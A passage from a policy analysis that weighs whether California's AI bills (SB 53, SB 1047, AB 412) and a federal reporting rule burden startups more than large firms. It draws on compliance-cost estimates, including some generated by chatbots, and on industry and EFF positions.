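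Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divided BIS's total among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that TechNet, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce told BIS its total was much too low. These groups had an interest in a high figure because they represent companies that would have had to file the reports. But agencies often have little basis for a low figure, because their estimates tend to rest on an analyst's personal judgment.

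Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work under the same rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), he used the same method on a draft of the RAISE Act that still required outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These figures are language-model guesses, and the fourfold spread for one rule suggests they are unreliable, but the highest is useful as a pessimistic case.

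The table shows what two of these workloads would cost a small and a large company. One is the 333 hours derived from BIS's total, and the other is the chatbots' highest figure, 2,810 hours. The wage of $100.61 an hour is the lawyers' rate in California's official cost estimate for its privacy regulations. The last row assumes an outside firm that charges $1,000 an hour.

| First-year workload | Cost | Startup with $2 million in revenue | Company with $500 million in revenue | Share of a $140 million training run |
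|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at $100.61 | $33,500 | 1.7 percent of revenue | 0.007 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 2,810 hours at $100.61 | $283,000 | 14 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 2,810 hours at $1,000 | $2.8 million | 140 percent | 0.6 percent | 2 percent |

In every row the startup's burden is 250 times the larger company's. Kevin Frazier made the same point in a discussion published by Lawfare, calling compliance costs close to negligible as a share of the largest companies' revenue. EFF's objection would be right if a law covered both companies. But a startup with $2 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties, and the law doesn't apply to it at all unless its investors have paid for an enormous training run. If they have, compliance adds at most about 2 percent to the cost of the run.

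European estimates are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of development costs, for making some AI systems comply with the AI Act. These are upper limits for the Act in general and don't isolate the cost of its duties for models above 10^25 operations. A fixed cost of €400,000 would hurt competition more than a 17 percent surcharge, because it could end a small project, while the surcharge would take the same share from every developer.

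None of these figures includes the cost of waiting, which matters most for a government license. The Romney bill would have allowed reviews of up to 90 days. A large company can sell its other products in the meantime, but a startup with one model may have no income until the review ends. EFF's objection that such rules favor incumbents is therefore more convincing against the licenses it criticized in 2023 than against disclosure laws.

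AI may reduce the work of complying with these rules. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) proposes that some regulations take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them, which would reduce large firms' advantage over small ones. Automation would not help an open-weight publisher that is liable for someone else's misuse of its model.

### What the large companies' opposition shows

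Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, which is fair evidence that they didn't expect it to protect their position. Meta told legislators that the bill would deter innovation, and Google warned that California could become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, Local News Matters reported. More than 130 startup founders also signed a letter against the bill.

Meta's objection to the bill doesn't prove that the bill would have left competition unharmed. A law can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more. The GDPR seems to have done this, since technology companies' profits fell while the market became more concentrated. Meta also had another reason to object, because it released its models openly and feared being held responsible for what others did with them.

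Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Anthropic praised SB 53, OpenAI and Meta saw some merit in it without endorsing it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to its burdens. A company's position on a bill can depend on its business model, its reputation or what it already does voluntarily, so it is a poor guide to who would have to pay.

### The same argument against AB 412

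Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025 to help copyright owners find out whether developers had trained generative AI on their work. In March, EFF predicted that small developers would leave the market or lose their independence in partnerships. In June, it wrote that a two-person startup would face the same burdens as Google or Meta, and that the bill would build "a regulatory moat around the incumbents".

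EFF repeated the argument in a letter to a Senate committee on June 1, 2026. EFF (2026) called the burden "effectively impossible" because the Copyright Office has no reliable way to search for works in bulk and a single website may contain millions of posts with unknown owners. It added that the bill would entrench the larger companies that could at least attempt to comply. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) had also warned that startups might lack the resources to comply.

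The objection applies much more to AB 412 than to SB 53 or the final SB 1047. AB 412 had no minimum for revenue, training cost or compute. Its exemptions covered models trained only on freely available, licensed or self-owned material, and noncommercial research by universities and governments. A small company that trained on ordinary web pages would have had few ways to avoid its requirements.

Legislators addressed some of EFF's concerns after its June letter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a version that gave developers 30 days to answer a copyright owner's request. The bill covered only commercial use or releases with "reasonably foreseeable commercial use". That would have exempted a hobbyist's private experiment, but perhaps not an open-weight release that any business could download. The last text, the California Legislature's *AB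 412* (2025), as amended on June 30, 2026, also gave developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue. Developers would still have had to search all their relevant training data for near-copies. The bill did not advance because a committee held it on August 13.

EFF was less accurate about who would welcome the bill. It predicted in its first article that Big Tech would "celebrate" if AB 412 forced developers to pay copyright owners. But the Senate committee listed the trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress and CCIA as opponents, along with EFF, Public Knowledge and Creative Commons. CCIA (2025) also used EFF's argument, calling the burden devastating for startups and small businesses. Large companies may dislike a law that would also handicap their rivals, as with SB 1047, but their trade associations had their own obvious interest in avoiding copyright lawsuits.

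EFF has consistently applied the incumbency objection to licensing, SB 1047 and AB 412, but its preferred alternative, laws on how people use AI, raises the same problem. Rinehart reports California's official estimate that its rules on automated decisions would require 240 to 360 hours of programming per business in the first year, or about $22,000 to $33,000. In the widest scenario, the rules would apply to 52,326 businesses, while the BIS reporting rule would have covered at most 15. EFF may consider protection from unfair hiring or lending decisions worth that cost, and it may want exemptions for small firms. But fixed costs count against these laws too if they are a reason to reject rules on models.

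### Is there a remedy for concentration?

In its articles on AB 412, EFF calls only in general terms for policies that "promote competition". Its most specific remedy in these debates is still the public computing cluster it supported in 2024. The ACLU's coalition also wanted public access to data and computing power, and it asked regulators to watch how cloud companies treat open models that compete with their own.

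These remedies address the cost of training, which is a much larger barrier than paperwork. A $140 million training run costs about 500 times as much as paying an in-house lawyer to do the highest workload in the table, so removing every reporting duty would bring a small developer hardly any closer to the frontier. Public computing could help more, but the consortium planning CalCompute, California's cluster, has until January 1, 2027 to report on the cluster's structure and funding, according to the National Law Review. Unless the state pays for a very large cluster, CalCompute will probably help researchers and startups adapt existing models, and they would then depend on companies continuing to release open models.
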